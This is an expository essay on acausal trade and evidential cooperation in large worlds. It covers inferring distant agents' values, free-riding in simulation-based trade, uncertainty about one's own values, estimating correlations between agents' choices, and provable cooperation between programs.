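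An agent also has to decide which version of a partner's values to serve. If a thirsty woman asks for a glass of water without knowing that it is poisoned, most people would refuse her for her own sake. Oesterheld would likewise consider what distant partners would want if they were better informed, provided they would approve of his doing so. But he sees how easily this can become self-deception. He is tempted to think that environmentalists would support intervening in nature if they understood how much wild animals suffer. An environmentalist might equally think that Oesterheld would want nature left alone if he took the time to appreciate it. Both could then do what they already wanted to do while believing that they were serving each other's values.

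A sceptic might conclude that we should stop guessing and serve only our own values. Oesterheld replies that we don't know how common our own values are either. If everyone on Earth agreed about what matters, we might be justified in giving little weight to any specific alternative. Since people disagree, whatever values we hold, other values are probably about as common on Earth. (One's own values are some evidence about others', but that is a separate matter.)

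This is a fair answer to someone who wants to ignore everyone else's values, but it leaves open how much an agent gains by considering them. In the earlier example, giving x units costs the giver x²/2. If two partners are certain of each other but each has only a 30 per cent chance of choosing a gift the other wants, each partner's expected gain falls from 0.5 to 0.045, because each unit is worth less on average and each partner therefore gives fewer units.

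Oesterheld also suggests leaving the guessing to better-informed successors. People today could do research on ECL, spread the idea, or try to ensure that future AIs cooperate in this way. None of this requires knowing what distant agents want, but estimating its value requires predicting what those successors will learn and what deals they will then make.

### Norms that many civilisations might share

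Critch also thinks agents should look for what is widely shared, but he is more interested in norms than in goods. He argues that trading with one civilisation at a time is inefficient, and that it is better to ask what distant civilisations in general would value, so that many respond at once. Civilisations can also agree on rules for treating each other, and he calls the broadly acceptable ones "acausal normalcy". To find these rules, a civilisation reasons about which norms others would endorse after similar reasoning. Critch thinks moral philosophers have long done something like this.

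Critch's main candidates are norms about respecting boundaries. A boundary, in his sense, is anything that roughly separates one region from another causally, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border. Respecting a boundary means seeking the consent of whoever is on the other side. To many people, "get my consent before entering my home" seems a deeper norm than "follow this season's fashions", and Critch suggests this is because it concerns a boundary. The corresponding norm on a cosmic scale would be that a distant civilisation should not fill our surroundings with copies of itself unless we agree.

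Aster could infer a norm like this without knowing whether Briar cares about art or animals. Critch adds that nearly everyone would prefer norms that others can discover in time to follow them, which is another reason for optimism. He also argues that boundaries come before any single goal that all civilisations might share. Even if that goal were simple to state, they would have to check that no group would merge and overthrow it, which is a question about boundaries. A similar problem arises in Treutlein's model when smaller groups can do better by dealing among themselves.

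However, Critch does not argue at length that boundary norms are widespread, and he says he cannot give a complete list of them. One commenter on the essay doubted that useful high-level regularities of this kind exist for acausal trade in general. Another, more sympathetic commenter conceded that his strongest arguments for such regularities depend on the physics of our universe. Things here mostly affect what is near them, so it is unsurprising that living things have skins and membranes, but a universe with different laws might have nothing that resembles a boundary. This is less of a problem for an agent that hopes to deal only with distant regions of our own universe, where the physics is presumably the same.

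The first commenter's other doubt would apply even there. He thinks people respect each other's boundaries because violating them risks retaliation. If so, the norm may hold only among parties of roughly equal power, and its popularity among humans is poor evidence about civilisations that can ignore their neighbours' objections.

Even an agent that has correctly inferred a norm can't calculate what following it is worth. It would need to know how much distant civilisations care whether strangers follow the norm and how many of them would do anything in return. The norm may also not settle difficult cases. Aster would like Briar to treat its wild animals for parasites, but the animals can't consent, and it is unclear whether treating them would violate a boundary or help protect one.

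### Sampling and free-riding

A civilisation with enough computing power could try to learn what others want by simulating a sample of them. Tom Davidson argues in *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade* (2026) that traders would want to simulate worlds like ours, because we are about to develop the ability to commit to lasting deals. Even someone who simulated Earth for entertainment would learn who holds power after artificial general intelligence arrives and what they value, and could sell that information to traders. But such a sample might be biased. A commenter noted that an entertainer might rerun an event ten times and keep the most entertaining result.

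Davidson asked for reasons why acausal trade might not happen, and a commenter gave him a more serious one. There are too many civilisations to simulate them all, so a trader has to simulate a sample and use the statistics to decide how to trade. A civilisation outside the sample is then treated the same whether or not it gives anything. It can benefit without giving anything, and if enough civilisations do this, trade may break down.

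Davidson replied that if each civilisation simulates a million others, each should also be simulated a million times, because every additional civilisation to simulate is also an additional simulator. He suggested that there is a stable arrangement in which each civilisation gives only to those it simulates, and only if it sees them giving to those they simulate.

Davidson's counting is correct on average. If the samples are random, only about one civilisation in 22,000 would have no simulator, even with just ten simulations each. His rule can also give civilisations a reason to give. Suppose the giver loses 1 unit of value with each gift and the recipient gains 100. If everyone follows the rule, a civilisation gives about a million gifts and receives about a million, for a net gain of 99 million units, not counting the resources used for simulations. If it refused to give, it would save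 1 million units and lose 100 million. These figures are the same however many civilisations exist, so a large number of civilisations doesn't by itself make free-riding worthwhile.

The share of civilisations that take part matters much more. If all do, a simulation is worth running as long as it uses less than the 99 units it brings in on average. If only one in a million does, a civilisation has to run about a million simulations to find one partner, so each simulation has to use less than a ten-thousandth of a unit. This is the earlier problem about the resources modelling takes, and Davidson's reply does not solve it.

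The rule as Davidson states it has a further weakness. A civilisation that gives to everyone it simulates, without checking whether they give to others, would still qualify for gifts while rewarding free-riders. To stop this, Aster would have to check that Briar withholds gifts from those who refuse to give. It could only do so by looking at the simulations that the simulated Briar runs. If each civilisation runs a million simulations, there are a million million at the second level alone. Proofs of the kind that Critch recommends might provide a shortcut, but only for civilisations whose policies Aster already knows.

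Davidson also suggests that a civilisation could insert its own universe into the simulations its simulated partners run, which he says would guarantee two-way trade. But if Aster did this inside its simulation of Briar, the real Briar would still choose its own sample, which probably would not include Aster. The arrangement in which nobody gives is stable too, because searching for givers would then waste resources. Davidson leaves open whether civilisations could reach the better arrangement, in which they do give.

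On Earth, governments deal with free-riding by making people pay. *Moral public goods are a big deal*, by the research organisation Forethought, recommends taxation to fund goods that many people value. It warns against a world of millions of independent states that nobody can compel to contribute. Civilisations that can't affect each other have the same problem, because none of them can compel another to contribute.

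ECL gives Aster a reason not to free-ride even without simulations, since civilisations that reason similarly would probably free-ride too. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to ECL, argues that we probably have some influence of this kind over extremely many agents, though less over those who differ more from us. Civilisations outside this group can still free-ride. If Aster fosters art for cooperative art lovers, uncooperative ones enjoy it too, but the cooperative ones receive no less. A civilisation could also lose its reason to give by learning too much about what the others will do, as Ann did after the postal worker's forecast.

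## Knowing one's own values

The people of Aster know exactly what they want, which is less suffering anywhere. Human traders are usually less sure. To estimate what an acausal deal is worth to her, Ann has to know how much she values what she would give up at home and what distant agents would do in places she will never see. If she misjudges these values, she can lose from a deal even if she is right about her partners in every respect.

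### What a trader has to know about itself

A partner in an unreachable place can do nothing for Ann unless she cares about what happens there. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Help me understand how do multiverse acausal trades work* points out that we could still care what happens aboard a spaceship after it crosses an event horizon, even though nothing can return or send a signal back. But Ann might care about the crew because they left from Earth, and feel nothing for strangers on a planet with no connection to hers. The beneficiaries of an acausal deal are generally such strangers.

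How much an agent loses by giving resources away depends on whether each further unit matters less to her than the last. Someone who wants a comfortable life for her family would lose little by giving away most of a galaxy, but someone who wants as many happy lives as possible would lose far more, because she could always use more resources. *Universes can specialize* (2026), a post about trade between universes, describes the gains as astronomical, but it assumes an agent that has already reflected and settled on a linear utility function, in which each further unit of resources is worth as much as the last.

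Philosophers disagree about whether value is linear in this way, so Ann can't look up an accepted answer. Beckstead (2013) argues in his doctoral thesis against views on which additional lives have diminishing marginal value. Global Priorities Project's *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste* opens with the opposing worry that people may not want a plan for helping the world to depend on the benefits of extra people growing in proportion to their number.

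She also needs to know whether her utilities add up across places, as Treutlein's model assumes. Suppose, for illustration, that she values flourishing towns. Her own world has 100 of them, and the universe has a million. A deal would have her give up 19 towns at home while a partner builds 100 in a region that had none. If she takes the square root of the number of towns in each region and adds the results, she loses 1 unit and gains 10. If she takes the square root of the total number everywhere, she loses about 0.01 and gains 0.05. The deal is good either way, but on the second calculation she gains so little that a slight attachment to her own towns could outweigh it.

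Most people value several things and have to know how much of one they would give up for another. A deal in which Ann gives up 10 units of art for 30 units of relief from suffering is worthwhile if she values a unit of relief at more than a third of a unit of art. If her answer varies between a fifth and a half depending on how she is asked, the deal is worth anything from a loss of 4 units of art to a gain of 5.

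### Why people lack this knowledge

A programmer could in principle write a machine's goal in a known part of its code, where anyone could read it. Humans have feelings, habits, principles and loyalties that often conflict, and we don't know how to read a correct list of someone's values from their brain. Someone who has campaigned for a cause for years may discover that she mostly wanted her friends' approval. She then has to decide whether the cause still matters to her, because the discovery doesn't settle that.

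Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about decision theory for many years, thinks this problem is widespread. His list of neglected problems, *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), includes the idea that human morality is often the result of status games that amplify random aspects of human value. If so, Ann's firmest principles may depend largely on the people she has spent time with. The list also mentions positional values, such as wanting to rank above others. A distant partner can't improve Ann's standing among her neighbours, so to the extent that she wants status, she has little to gain from an acausal deal.

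People get some practice at trading off ordinary goods. Ann learns what a quiet flat is worth to her by paying rent and living with the result, but she gets no such practice with happiness in another universe. Goods in another universe may also be strange. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), an essay about influencing universes much larger than ours, Dai lists several mistakes that could waste enormous value, including a failure to work out how to value unfamiliar processes and entities in other universes. Briar might relieve distress in creatures so unlike any animal on Earth that Ann can't tell whether their distress is the kind of suffering she cares about.

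### What one would value after reflection

Some of this uncertainty would remain even if Ann knew all the facts. She might know everything about Briar's animals and still wonder how much their suffering should count against a great work of art. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. Some philosophers explain how people can be mistaken about their own values by appealing to idealised values, the values a person would hold after full reflection, with all the relevant information and without confusion. On this view, if Ann has a credence of 25 per cent that she values distant places, she thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that she would value them after such reflection.

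The difficulty is that different ways of reflecting could lead her to different values. Suppose that if she spent ten years among astronomers and then ten years raising children, she would come to care about life in every galaxy, but in the opposite order she would conclude that only people she can know and help matter to her. She would learn the same facts and approve of her conclusion either way. Deciding which conclusion reveals her real values therefore requires deciding which way of reflecting is right.

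Ann could choose how to reflect according to her present preferences, but these may conflict too, or be mistaken. Choosing the way she would prefer after reflecting is circular. Requiring her to approve of the process afterwards doesn't help much, because successful brainwashing also leaves people glad that it happened. A fully informed Ann would need a mind far larger than any human's. She might value things that the present Ann can't understand, and it isn't obvious that the present Ann should defer to her.

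A defender of idealised values can reply that different ways of reflecting might lead to similar conclusions, or at least to ones that overlap considerably. Hardly any version of Ann would want to torture animals for fun. Partial agreement could be enough for some deals. If every version cares about severe suffering wherever it occurs, Ann can accept a deal that brings a lot of relief and requires her to give up little, without deciding how much she values distant art. The versions seem less likely to all agree on an exact rate of exchange between relief and art, or on how fast the value of further resources declines.

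Where they disagree, Ann may have to decide whether to care about distant places, because she may have no settled value to discover. Her 25 per cent would then not be the probability of any fact about her, and more evidence wouldn't necessarily narrow it down. Deciding to care could even make a deal worth joining, although her present values might give her no reason to decide that way.

### A break-even example

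Suppose that such a credence does make sense, and consider an illustrative deal that costs Ann 10 units. It returns 40 if she values distant places and nothing if she doesn't. If p is her credence that she does, her expected gain is

40p − 10

She breaks even at a credence of 25 per cent. If she can only place her credence somewhere between 10 and 60 per cent, her expected gain lies anywhere between −6 and +14, and she can't say whether she should join. (Whether to act on a range like this is a general problem about uncertainty.)

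The range matters less if the deal requires Ann to give up very little or very much. She gains at every credence between 10 and 60 per cent if she gives up less than 4 units, and loses at every one if she gives up more than 24. So if she has so much at home that giving some of it away hardly matters to her, she may be able to join without knowing how much she cares about distant places.

The example also assumes that she can measure both views on one scale. If she cares about distant places, the deal gains her 30 units overall, and if she doesn't, it loses her 10. But a unit may not be the same size on both views. If a unit on the wider view, which includes distant places, counts for three times as much as a unit on the narrower one, she breaks even at a credence of 10 per cent in the wider view. If it counts for a third as much, she breaks even at 50 per cent. Moral philosophers have not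 agreed on how to make such comparisons.

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a different way to handle moral uncertainty. Each moral theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote on what to do. Dai noticed that the delegates might make deals about universes of different sizes. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, he recalls suggesting that a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of well-being, should have traded away influence in a universe as small as ours for influence in much larger ones. Someone who is partly a total utilitarian might then have to behave as if that deal had been made, and act on her other values here. Dai accepts that a total utilitarian may reject the argument. If the argument is right, though, Ann can't work out what to ask of Briar until she has worked out what deal the delegates for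 her own values would have made.

### Reflecting before trading

If Ann doesn't know what she values, she could try to find out before she joins anything. Oesterheld recommends promoting moral reflection as one of the practical implications of ECL.

In the example, suppose that reflection would tell Ann for certain whether she values distant places, and that she would join only if she does. She would then either gain 30 units or keep what she has, so her expected gain before reflecting is 30p. At a credence of 25 per cent, reflection is worth 7.5 units to her, because deciding immediately has an expected gain of zero. At 10 per cent, it is worth 3 units, because without it she would decline. At 60 per cent, it is worth 4 units, because without it she would join and expect 14 instead of 18. So at any credence from 10 to 60 per cent, she should reflect first if doing so would use up less than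 3 units.

This calculation assumes that what her partners give doesn't depend on whether she reflects, but in ECL, her choice of policy is evidence about theirs. If she reflects and withdraws because she finds she doesn't care about distant places, agents who reason similarly probably do the same. Suppose each of them independently has a 60 per cent chance of caring. If they all join without reflecting, each expects to gain 14 units. If they all reflect and only those who care join, each has a 60 per cent chance of joining, and an agent who joins gives up 10 units for an expected return of 24. Before reflecting, each therefore expects to gain 8.4 units. The average gain is lower because the agents who don't care about the return no longer give.

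They could avoid this loss by committing to the deal before they reflect, as updateless agents would. But then reflection would no longer keep anyone from making a sacrifice for something she doesn't value. It could still help them decide what to ask of each other.

### Leaving the bargain to successors

Dai wants our civilisation to become more philosophically competent, so that it can make these decisions well when it becomes able to act on them. He doesn't recommend attempting the bargain now. He thinks mistakes would be very easy to make without empirical feedback on such questions. He also wants AIs whose philosophical ability keeps up with their other abilities, so that they can correct their users' philosophical errors instead of deferring to them. A reader who reviewed the essay concluded that people with twenty-first-century brains shouldn't take actions aimed mainly at affecting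 other universes.

This advice suits Ann if she loses little by postponing the deal and her successors will care about what she would have cared about. *Universes can specialize* describes successors who would simulate other universes to learn what everyone there values. They would then know what their partners want, but would still need to decide what they wanted in return. If Ann's values depend on the order in which she has certain experiences, a more intelligent successor would face the same choice between ways of reflecting and might settle it differently than she would.

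She also needs a way to recognise a successor that is better at philosophy than she is. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* (2026), an interview with Dai, discusses whether people need to solve metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how it works, before they can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future. Another Forethought interview covers whether we could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, and why intelligent AIs won't necessarily converge on good values. Even though Ann can check a successor's arithmetic, she may have no independent way to check its conclusion that she cares about distant galaxies.

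### Choosing acts that are good on most candidate values

Ann could instead look for something worth doing whichever of her candidate values is right. CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* suggests a similar approach to uncertainty about what others want, in which cooperators use simple rules instead of calculating the best compromise for every decision. One such rule is to benefit other cooperators' values considerably when this requires little sacrifice, and to avoid harming them for small gains. CLR also discusses priorities that several value systems share, even if none would rank those priorities first.

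Suppose Ann can choose between an act worth 3 units on every view she takes seriously and another worth 12 on one view and −2 on the rest. She should choose the first unless her credence in the view that favours the second is above about 36 per cent. She only needs to know whether her credence is above that threshold, not its precise value. If she chooses the first act and that view turns out to be right, she has given up 9 units.

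CLR acknowledges a similar drawback for cooperators generally. Its simple rule is unlikely to go wrong, but would leave the gains from trade far below the maximum. And if everyone chooses actions that are good for many value systems, the values that are hardest to benefit could lose out. Someone with unusual values might do her share of this work and receive nothing she wants in return, because nobody looked for the rare opportunities to help her.

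### Whether a cooperator's own values matter

Oesterheld argues that cooperators should effectively adopt the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities. If a million cooperators have equal weights and different values, Ann's own values make up only a millionth of what she should pursue, so it hardly seems to matter whether she knows them.

That is a reasonable account of how she should act once she has joined, but she still needs her own values to decide whether to join. Suppose Ann and Bob both face the deal that takes 10 units and returns 40 to anyone who values distant places, and only Ann values them. Under the compromise, both would follow the same instructions, but Ann would gain 30 units and Bob would lose 10. Bob can't tell that he should decline unless he knows what he values.

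Ann's values can also distort her idea of the compromise without her noticing. In one version of this, which CLR calls "superrationalizing", people follow a different rule from the one they think they are following. If Ann's values are popular, she may reason crudely about what benefits most cooperators and expect others to do the same, which would suit her. But she accepts crude reasoning only because her values are popular, a reason that people with rare values don't have. They may make the opposite mistake by taking great care over rare values and assuming that everyone else will too. To correct for either bias, an agent needs some idea of its own values and how unusual they are.

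Ann's values are also one data point about everyone else's. Suppose she wants to know what share of potential partners care about distant places. If she at first considers every share from zero to 100 per cent equally likely, she expects half of them to care. If she then discovers that she cares, and can treat herself as a random member of the group, she should expect two-thirds to care. If she is only 60 per cent sure that she cares, her estimate rises from 50 per cent to just 53. If she had already learned about ten other members, five of whom cared, even being certain that she cares would raise her estimate only from 50 per cent to 54.

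Ann's planet and upbringing have shaped her values, so she isn't really a random member. But unlike most of her neighbours, she has considered an acausal deal, and so have her partners.

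## How far one agent's choice tells about another's

Ann's values are weak evidence about what her partners want, but her choice may be stronger evidence about what they do. In ECL, the evidence from her choice is her only reason to give anything up. The correlation between her choice and Bob's is the probability she assigns to Bob cooperating given that she does, minus the probability she assigns to him cooperating given that she doesn't.

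### How large the correlation has to be

Suppose Ann and Bob can each pay $1 to give the other $3. Lukas Finnveden, in *Asymmetric ECL* (2023), one of several posts he has written about ECL, uses this version of the prisoner's dilemma. If d is the correlation, paying changes Ann's expected payoff by

3d − 1

dollars, so she should pay if d is more than a third. If she thinks Bob is 80 per cent likely to pay if she does and 30 per cent likely if she doesn't, the correlation is 50 percentage points and she gains 50 cents on average. If the two probabilities are 95 and 90 per cent, she loses 85 cents on average by paying, although Bob is then more likely to pay.

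The threshold is this simple because paying leaves Ann $1 worse off whatever Bob does. In Hofstadter's version, a player who defects instead of cooperating gets $1 more if the other defects and $2 more if the other cooperates. Ann then also has to consider how likely Bob is to cooperate for reasons unrelated to her choice. The *Appendix* to an essay on superrational cooperation works out the result. Suppose Ann thinks there is a probability α that her choice and Bob's are certain to match. Otherwise they are unrelated, and Bob cooperates with probability Γ. The correlation is then α, and Ann should cooperate if

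α > (1 + Γ)/(3 + Γ)

The threshold is a third if an unrelated Bob would certainly defect, and a half if he would certainly cooperate. Against her near-copy, Ann needed a 5/7 chance that their choices would match, which is a correlation of 3/7, or about 43 percentage points. The *Appendix* leaves open how she should estimate Γ.

### Why nobody can measure it

To check a correlation directly, Ann would have to compare what Bob does when she pays with what he does when she doesn't, but she makes the choice only once. If she pays, she might later find out whether Bob paid too, but she can't test her estimate of how likely he would have been to pay if she hadn't. If Bob lives in another galaxy, she can't test either estimate.

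Past behaviour is imperfect evidence of whether two agents reason alike. If Ann and Bob have both cooperated in a hundred earlier games, they might reason alike, or each might simply be generous. In the second case, Ann can infer much less about Bob's choice from her own.

It isn't even clear what a better measurement would measure. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Foundations of rational agency*, part of a research agenda on cooperation and conflict, lists three things that evidential dependence between agents could mean:

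1. The agents tend to make the same decisions across some class of problems.
2. One agent's choice is evidence about how many agents in the world choose that way in similar situations.
3. The agents have similar source code, so the output of one is evidence about the output of the other.

These could give Ann different answers. She and Bob might agree about nearly every ordinary decision but disagree about strange ones, so the first depends on which class of problems she picks. The third requires a rigorous account of when two pieces of source code are similar, which we still lack, according to the agenda. A reader of the agenda added that an agent's reasons matter as well as its choice, because some reasons are more likely than others to be shared by other agents. If Ann pays because an argument for ECL persuaded her, she learns something about people who might find that argument persuasive,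 but she learns much less if she pays because Bob looks like her brother.

Suppose Ann could read all of Bob's code and her own, but could not predict what either would do. The output of Bob's code is a mathematical fact, so she could check a prediction about it by running the code. But to estimate the correlation between their choices, she also needs a probability for what Bob's code would output if hers output something it doesn't actually output. This is like asking which other sums would change if 7 + 5 were 13. She might have sensible intuitions about this, but no calculation could confirm them.

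Two agents can know all the same facts, make equally accurate predictions about everything that can be checked, and still disagree about how strongly their choices are correlated. This disagreement can ruin a deal without either of them finding out. Aster might judge that its choice is weak evidence about Briar's and keep its resources, while Briar judges that its own choice is strong evidence about Aster's and gives its resources away.

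### Settling a disagreement about a correlation

Suppose two of Aster's planners disagree. One thinks Briar is 90 per cent likely to help if Aster does and 30 per cent likely if it doesn't, a correlation of 60 points. The other thinks the correlation is 5 points. Researchers who study acausal trade have often disagreed in this way. The planners could look for a deal that is good on both estimates. They could also average the two, but an average ignores how each planner arrived at their estimate.

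A more ambitious proposal is to compare the rules of thumb behind the numbers. The planners can't test these rules on Briar, but they can test them on other questions, including mathematical ones that neither of them cares about, and rely on whichever rules predicted best. The proposal borrows from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. It treats rules of thumb as traders betting on those statements, and gives the successful ones more influence over the probabilities.

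The planners could each pick their own most successful rules and combine them. This takes little computation, but a rule might have done well only because the rules it competed with were poor. A more thorough approach is to pool all the rules from the start and test them against everything either planner has observed.

The planners still have to trust that rules that work on checkable questions also work on correlations. That seems reasonable for near-copies, since almost any sensible rule will give them a high correlation. It is more doubtful for partners with very different minds, and the gains from trade come largely from partners who differ at least in their values. A rule may also predict well partly because it already reflects what Briar does, in which case the planners can no longer use it to work out what their own choice would indicate.

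Aster and Briar also cannot pool their rules with each other, so they can only hope that capable reasoners end up with similar ones. Selection favours rules that predict real outcomes. It might also leave civilisations with similar beliefs about correlations, but it acts more weakly on those beliefs because so many of them are never tested.

### Correlations that differ between the two sides

Ann's correlation with Bob can differ from Bob's correlation with Ann, because each depends on that agent's own credences. Finnveden therefore treats them as separate quantities. He calls each one the influence an agent thinks it has, though this influence is not causal.

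If one side can adjust how much it gives, a deal that benefits both is possible when

(Ann's influence on Bob) × (Bob's influence on Ann) × (Ann's leverage) × (Bob's leverage) > 1

where leverage is how much the recipient gains for each unit the giver loses. Suppose Ann can pay $1 to give Bob $5, Bob can send Ann any amount, and each has an influence of 50 points. The product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25, so a deal is possible. If Bob sends $2.33, each of them expects to gain about 17 cents. If Bob thinks his influence is only 30 points, the product drops to 0.75 and no amount he could send would satisfy both of them.

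The condition changes in a large universe, where an agent's loss includes what others who share its values give away, as in Treutlein's model. Finnveden imagines that Ann wants only paperclips and Bob wants only staples. Ann can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1, while Bob pays $6 to make either. Each has an influence of 10 percentage points on the other. If they were the only two agents, the product would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.06, far too low to meet the condition.

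Now suppose there are huge numbers of agents like each of them, with an influence of 20 points on others of their own kind. Finnveden divides each side's influence on the other kind by its influence on its own kind. The product becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 6 = 1.5, and a deal is possible. Here too, only relative influence matters. (Whether it makes sense to add up so many weak correlations is a separate question, about small probabilities.)

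An agent that can't say whether its influence is 1 point or 10 might still be able to estimate a ratio, but the ratio may be low. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. If the difference were tenfold on both sides, a deal would require the product of the two agents' leverages to exceed 100. Ann and Bob's product is only 6. Aster and Briar, who can each provide 100 units by giving up 1, could still make a deal because their product is 10,000.

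### Whom to help when influence runs in a circle

Influence can also run in only one direction. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden considers three people who can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Ann thinks she has an influence of 50 points on Bob, Bob thinks he has the same influence on Carol, and Carol thinks she has it on Ann. Each thinks they have no influence on the remaining person.

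Ann should help Carol, who thinks she can influence Ann, because Bob's corresponding choice is to help Ann. Sending $3 to Carol therefore gives Ann an expected gain of 0.5 × $3 − $1, or 50 cents. If Ann instead helped Bob, whom she influences, his corresponding choice would be to help Carol, which is worth nothing to Ann. Bob and Carol can reason in the same way, so Bob helps Ann and Carol helps Bob.

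This works only if the influence leads back to Ann or continues along an infinite line of agents. It also assumes that nobody can observe or predict what another person does. If people could predict one another, Ann would have further reasons to care about her own influence, as she does in Newcomb's problem when she asks how reliable the predictor is.

Ann can use the same reasoning to decide what to investigate. Suppose each link in the circle has a 50% chance of being real, meaning that one person's choice completely settles the next person's. Otherwise, the two choices are unrelated. Ann can pay 10 cents to find out whether one link is real before deciding whether to help Carol. The table shows what each policy is worth to her if Bob follows the corresponding policy whenever her influence on him is real.

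| Ann's policy | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Help Carol without investigating | $0.50 |
| Help Carol only if Ann really influences Bob | $0.15 |
| Help Carol only if Carol really influences Ann | $0.90 |

If Ann helps only if she influences Bob, she saves 50 cents on average by helping less often. But under the corresponding policy, Bob helps her only if he influences Carol, so she loses 75 cents of expected help. If Ann instead helps only if Carol influences her, she saves the same amount and loses nothing, because Bob now helps her only if she influences him, and in all other cases her choice had no bearing on his.

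Finnveden calls this conclusion "quite wild" and says it still puzzles him. It means Ann has no reason to investigate her own influence except where it bears on someone else's. He finds some reassurance in symmetrical cases, where both sides want to know whether the correlation is high enough for a deal. Suppose Ann and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and their correlation is equally likely to be 50 points or 10. If both pay without checking, each expects to lose 10 cents. If both check and pay only when it is 50, each expects to gain 25 cents before the cost of checking.

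In the asymmetrical case, though, a bounded agent has a harder task than estimating its own correlations. To decide whom to help, Ann needs to know who thinks they can influence her. If those people live in distant civilisations, she has to guess their credences about that influence while knowing almost nothing about their minds, and she could not measure such influence even in her own case.

### How knowledge removes the correlation

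Once Ann knows whether Bob has paid, the probability that he paid is the same whether or not she pays (1 if he has, 0 if he hasn't). She can therefore no longer learn anything about his choice from her own, however similar they are. This is why the postal worker's forecast weakened Ann's reason to cooperate.

The correlation shrinks well before Ann is certain of Bob's choice. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to pay or not, and is 99 per cent sure that Bob will pay. Even if he is certain to pay when she does, he must be at least 98 per cent likely to pay when she doesn't. The correlation, which is the difference between these two probabilities, is therefore at most 2 percentage points. An agent can't be very confident of its partner's choice and also strongly correlated with it, unless it is about as confident of its own choice.

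Other information doesn't have this drawback. Learning whether Bob studied decision theory may raise or lower Ann's estimate of the correlation, but before she finds out, the expected value of her new estimate equals her current one. In the circle, an influence of 50 points was the average of two equally likely values, 100 and 0. Finnveden proves that the expected value stays the same if Ann is equally likely to get the information whichever choice she makes. Given his assumption that nobody can observe or predict another's choice, he thinks all information meets this condition except Bob's choice itself and its effects.

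So Ann can safely study how Bob thinks in general, but not by running a simulation of him that ends with his decision. If Bob is as complicated as a civilisation, she is safe from this danger because she has far too little computing power to predict him in detail.

Updateless choice is meant to help when Ann has learned too much. Before she knew what Bob did, she could compare the policy of paying regardless of what she learned with the policy of never paying. If choosing the first policy made Bob 50 percentage points more likely to choose it too, that policy was worth 50 cents to her. An updateless agent would still follow it after learning what Bob did.

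Finnveden argues that an agent following EDT wouldn't turn itself into an updateless agent, at least not the most natural kind. Suppose Ann and Bob each choose a successor, and the successors then play a game in which each can pay $1 to send the other $10. Ann can choose a successor that always defects or one that is updateless. She thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Bob chooses an updateless successor. If he does, it would almost certainly act the same way as an updateless successor of hers. Her updateless successor would therefore conclude that it should pay, since it expects to gain about 0.5 × $10 − $1, or $4.

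But Ann also thinks that her choice of successor is no evidence about which one Bob chooses or what his successor then does. So to her, the chance of receiving $10 is the same whichever she picks, and the updateless successor would spend $1 without raising it. She therefore picks the one that defects. Finnveden concludes that an EDT agent would want its successor to help the agents it was correlated with when it chose the successor, even if the successor's own correlations were different. He isn't sure exactly what procedure such a successor would follow.

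If he is right, Ann can preserve the correlations she has today by binding herself today, but she has no reason to act on correlations she has already lost. (Agents may also commit early to gain an advantage over others, which matters for threats.)

### When programs can prove that they cooperate

Some agents don't need to estimate a correlation because they can prove what the other will do. In open-source game theory, the players are programs that read each other's source code before choosing. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, begins with CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if and only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate, but one extra space in the code of either would make both defect.

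FairBot is less fragile. It looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs evidence about the other first. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove the conditional "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. The system can prove this conditional for the statement that both FairBots cooperate, since each cooperates if it finds a proof of that statement. So both cooperate, much as two sides using Payor's Lemma keep their deal.

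Barasz (2014) and five co-authors built a general theory of such agents, which can cooperate with programs unlike themselves and never cooperate with one that defects. However, real programs can't search through proofs of unlimited length. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and used it to show that bounded programs can cooperate too. The peer-reviewed version is Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem*. Two programs are guaranteed to cooperate under the following conditions:

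1. Each can read the other's full source code.
2. Both reason in a formal proof system that can express facts about programs and about its own proofs.
3. Each is fair, meaning that it cooperates whenever a proof within its length limit shows that the other cooperates with it.
4. Each program's length limit increases fast enough with the length of the other's code.
5. The basic length limit, which doesn't depend on the opponent, is large enough for both.

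The programs can differ in every other respect. With Critch's payoffs, each gets 2 instead of the 1 it would get if both defected. Neither has to estimate the other's behaviour, because it is a theorem that the two programs cooperate. *Math for AI safety* also describes work on automatically generating proofs that pairs of programs cooperate, using Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs.

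Humans don't meet these conditions. Ann has no source code that Bob could read, and she doesn't make decisions by searching for proofs in a formal system. Even if someone showed her a proof that Bob would cooperate, she could still change her mind and defect, so she isn't reliably fair in the required sense. Critch describes mutual access to source code as an extreme scenario for two humans. Friends cooperate without it, but they have watched each other behave for years.

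Institutions come somewhat closer to transparency. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, point out that one company can read another's bylaws. But their results require full visibility into how the other institution actually operates, and a company's staff may not follow its bylaws. Critch and colleagues add that the outcomes of even single games between transparent programs remain counterintuitive and poorly understood.

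With an unknown partner, the first condition fails completely. Aster could write a fair program based on a guess at Briar's code, but a proof about the guess applies to Briar only if the guess is right. Briar would also need to have guessed Aster's code. Aster would again have to estimate how likely such a partner is, and to judge without proof how its decision to rely on a fair program correlates with Briar's choice.

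## Estimating the payoff of deterrence

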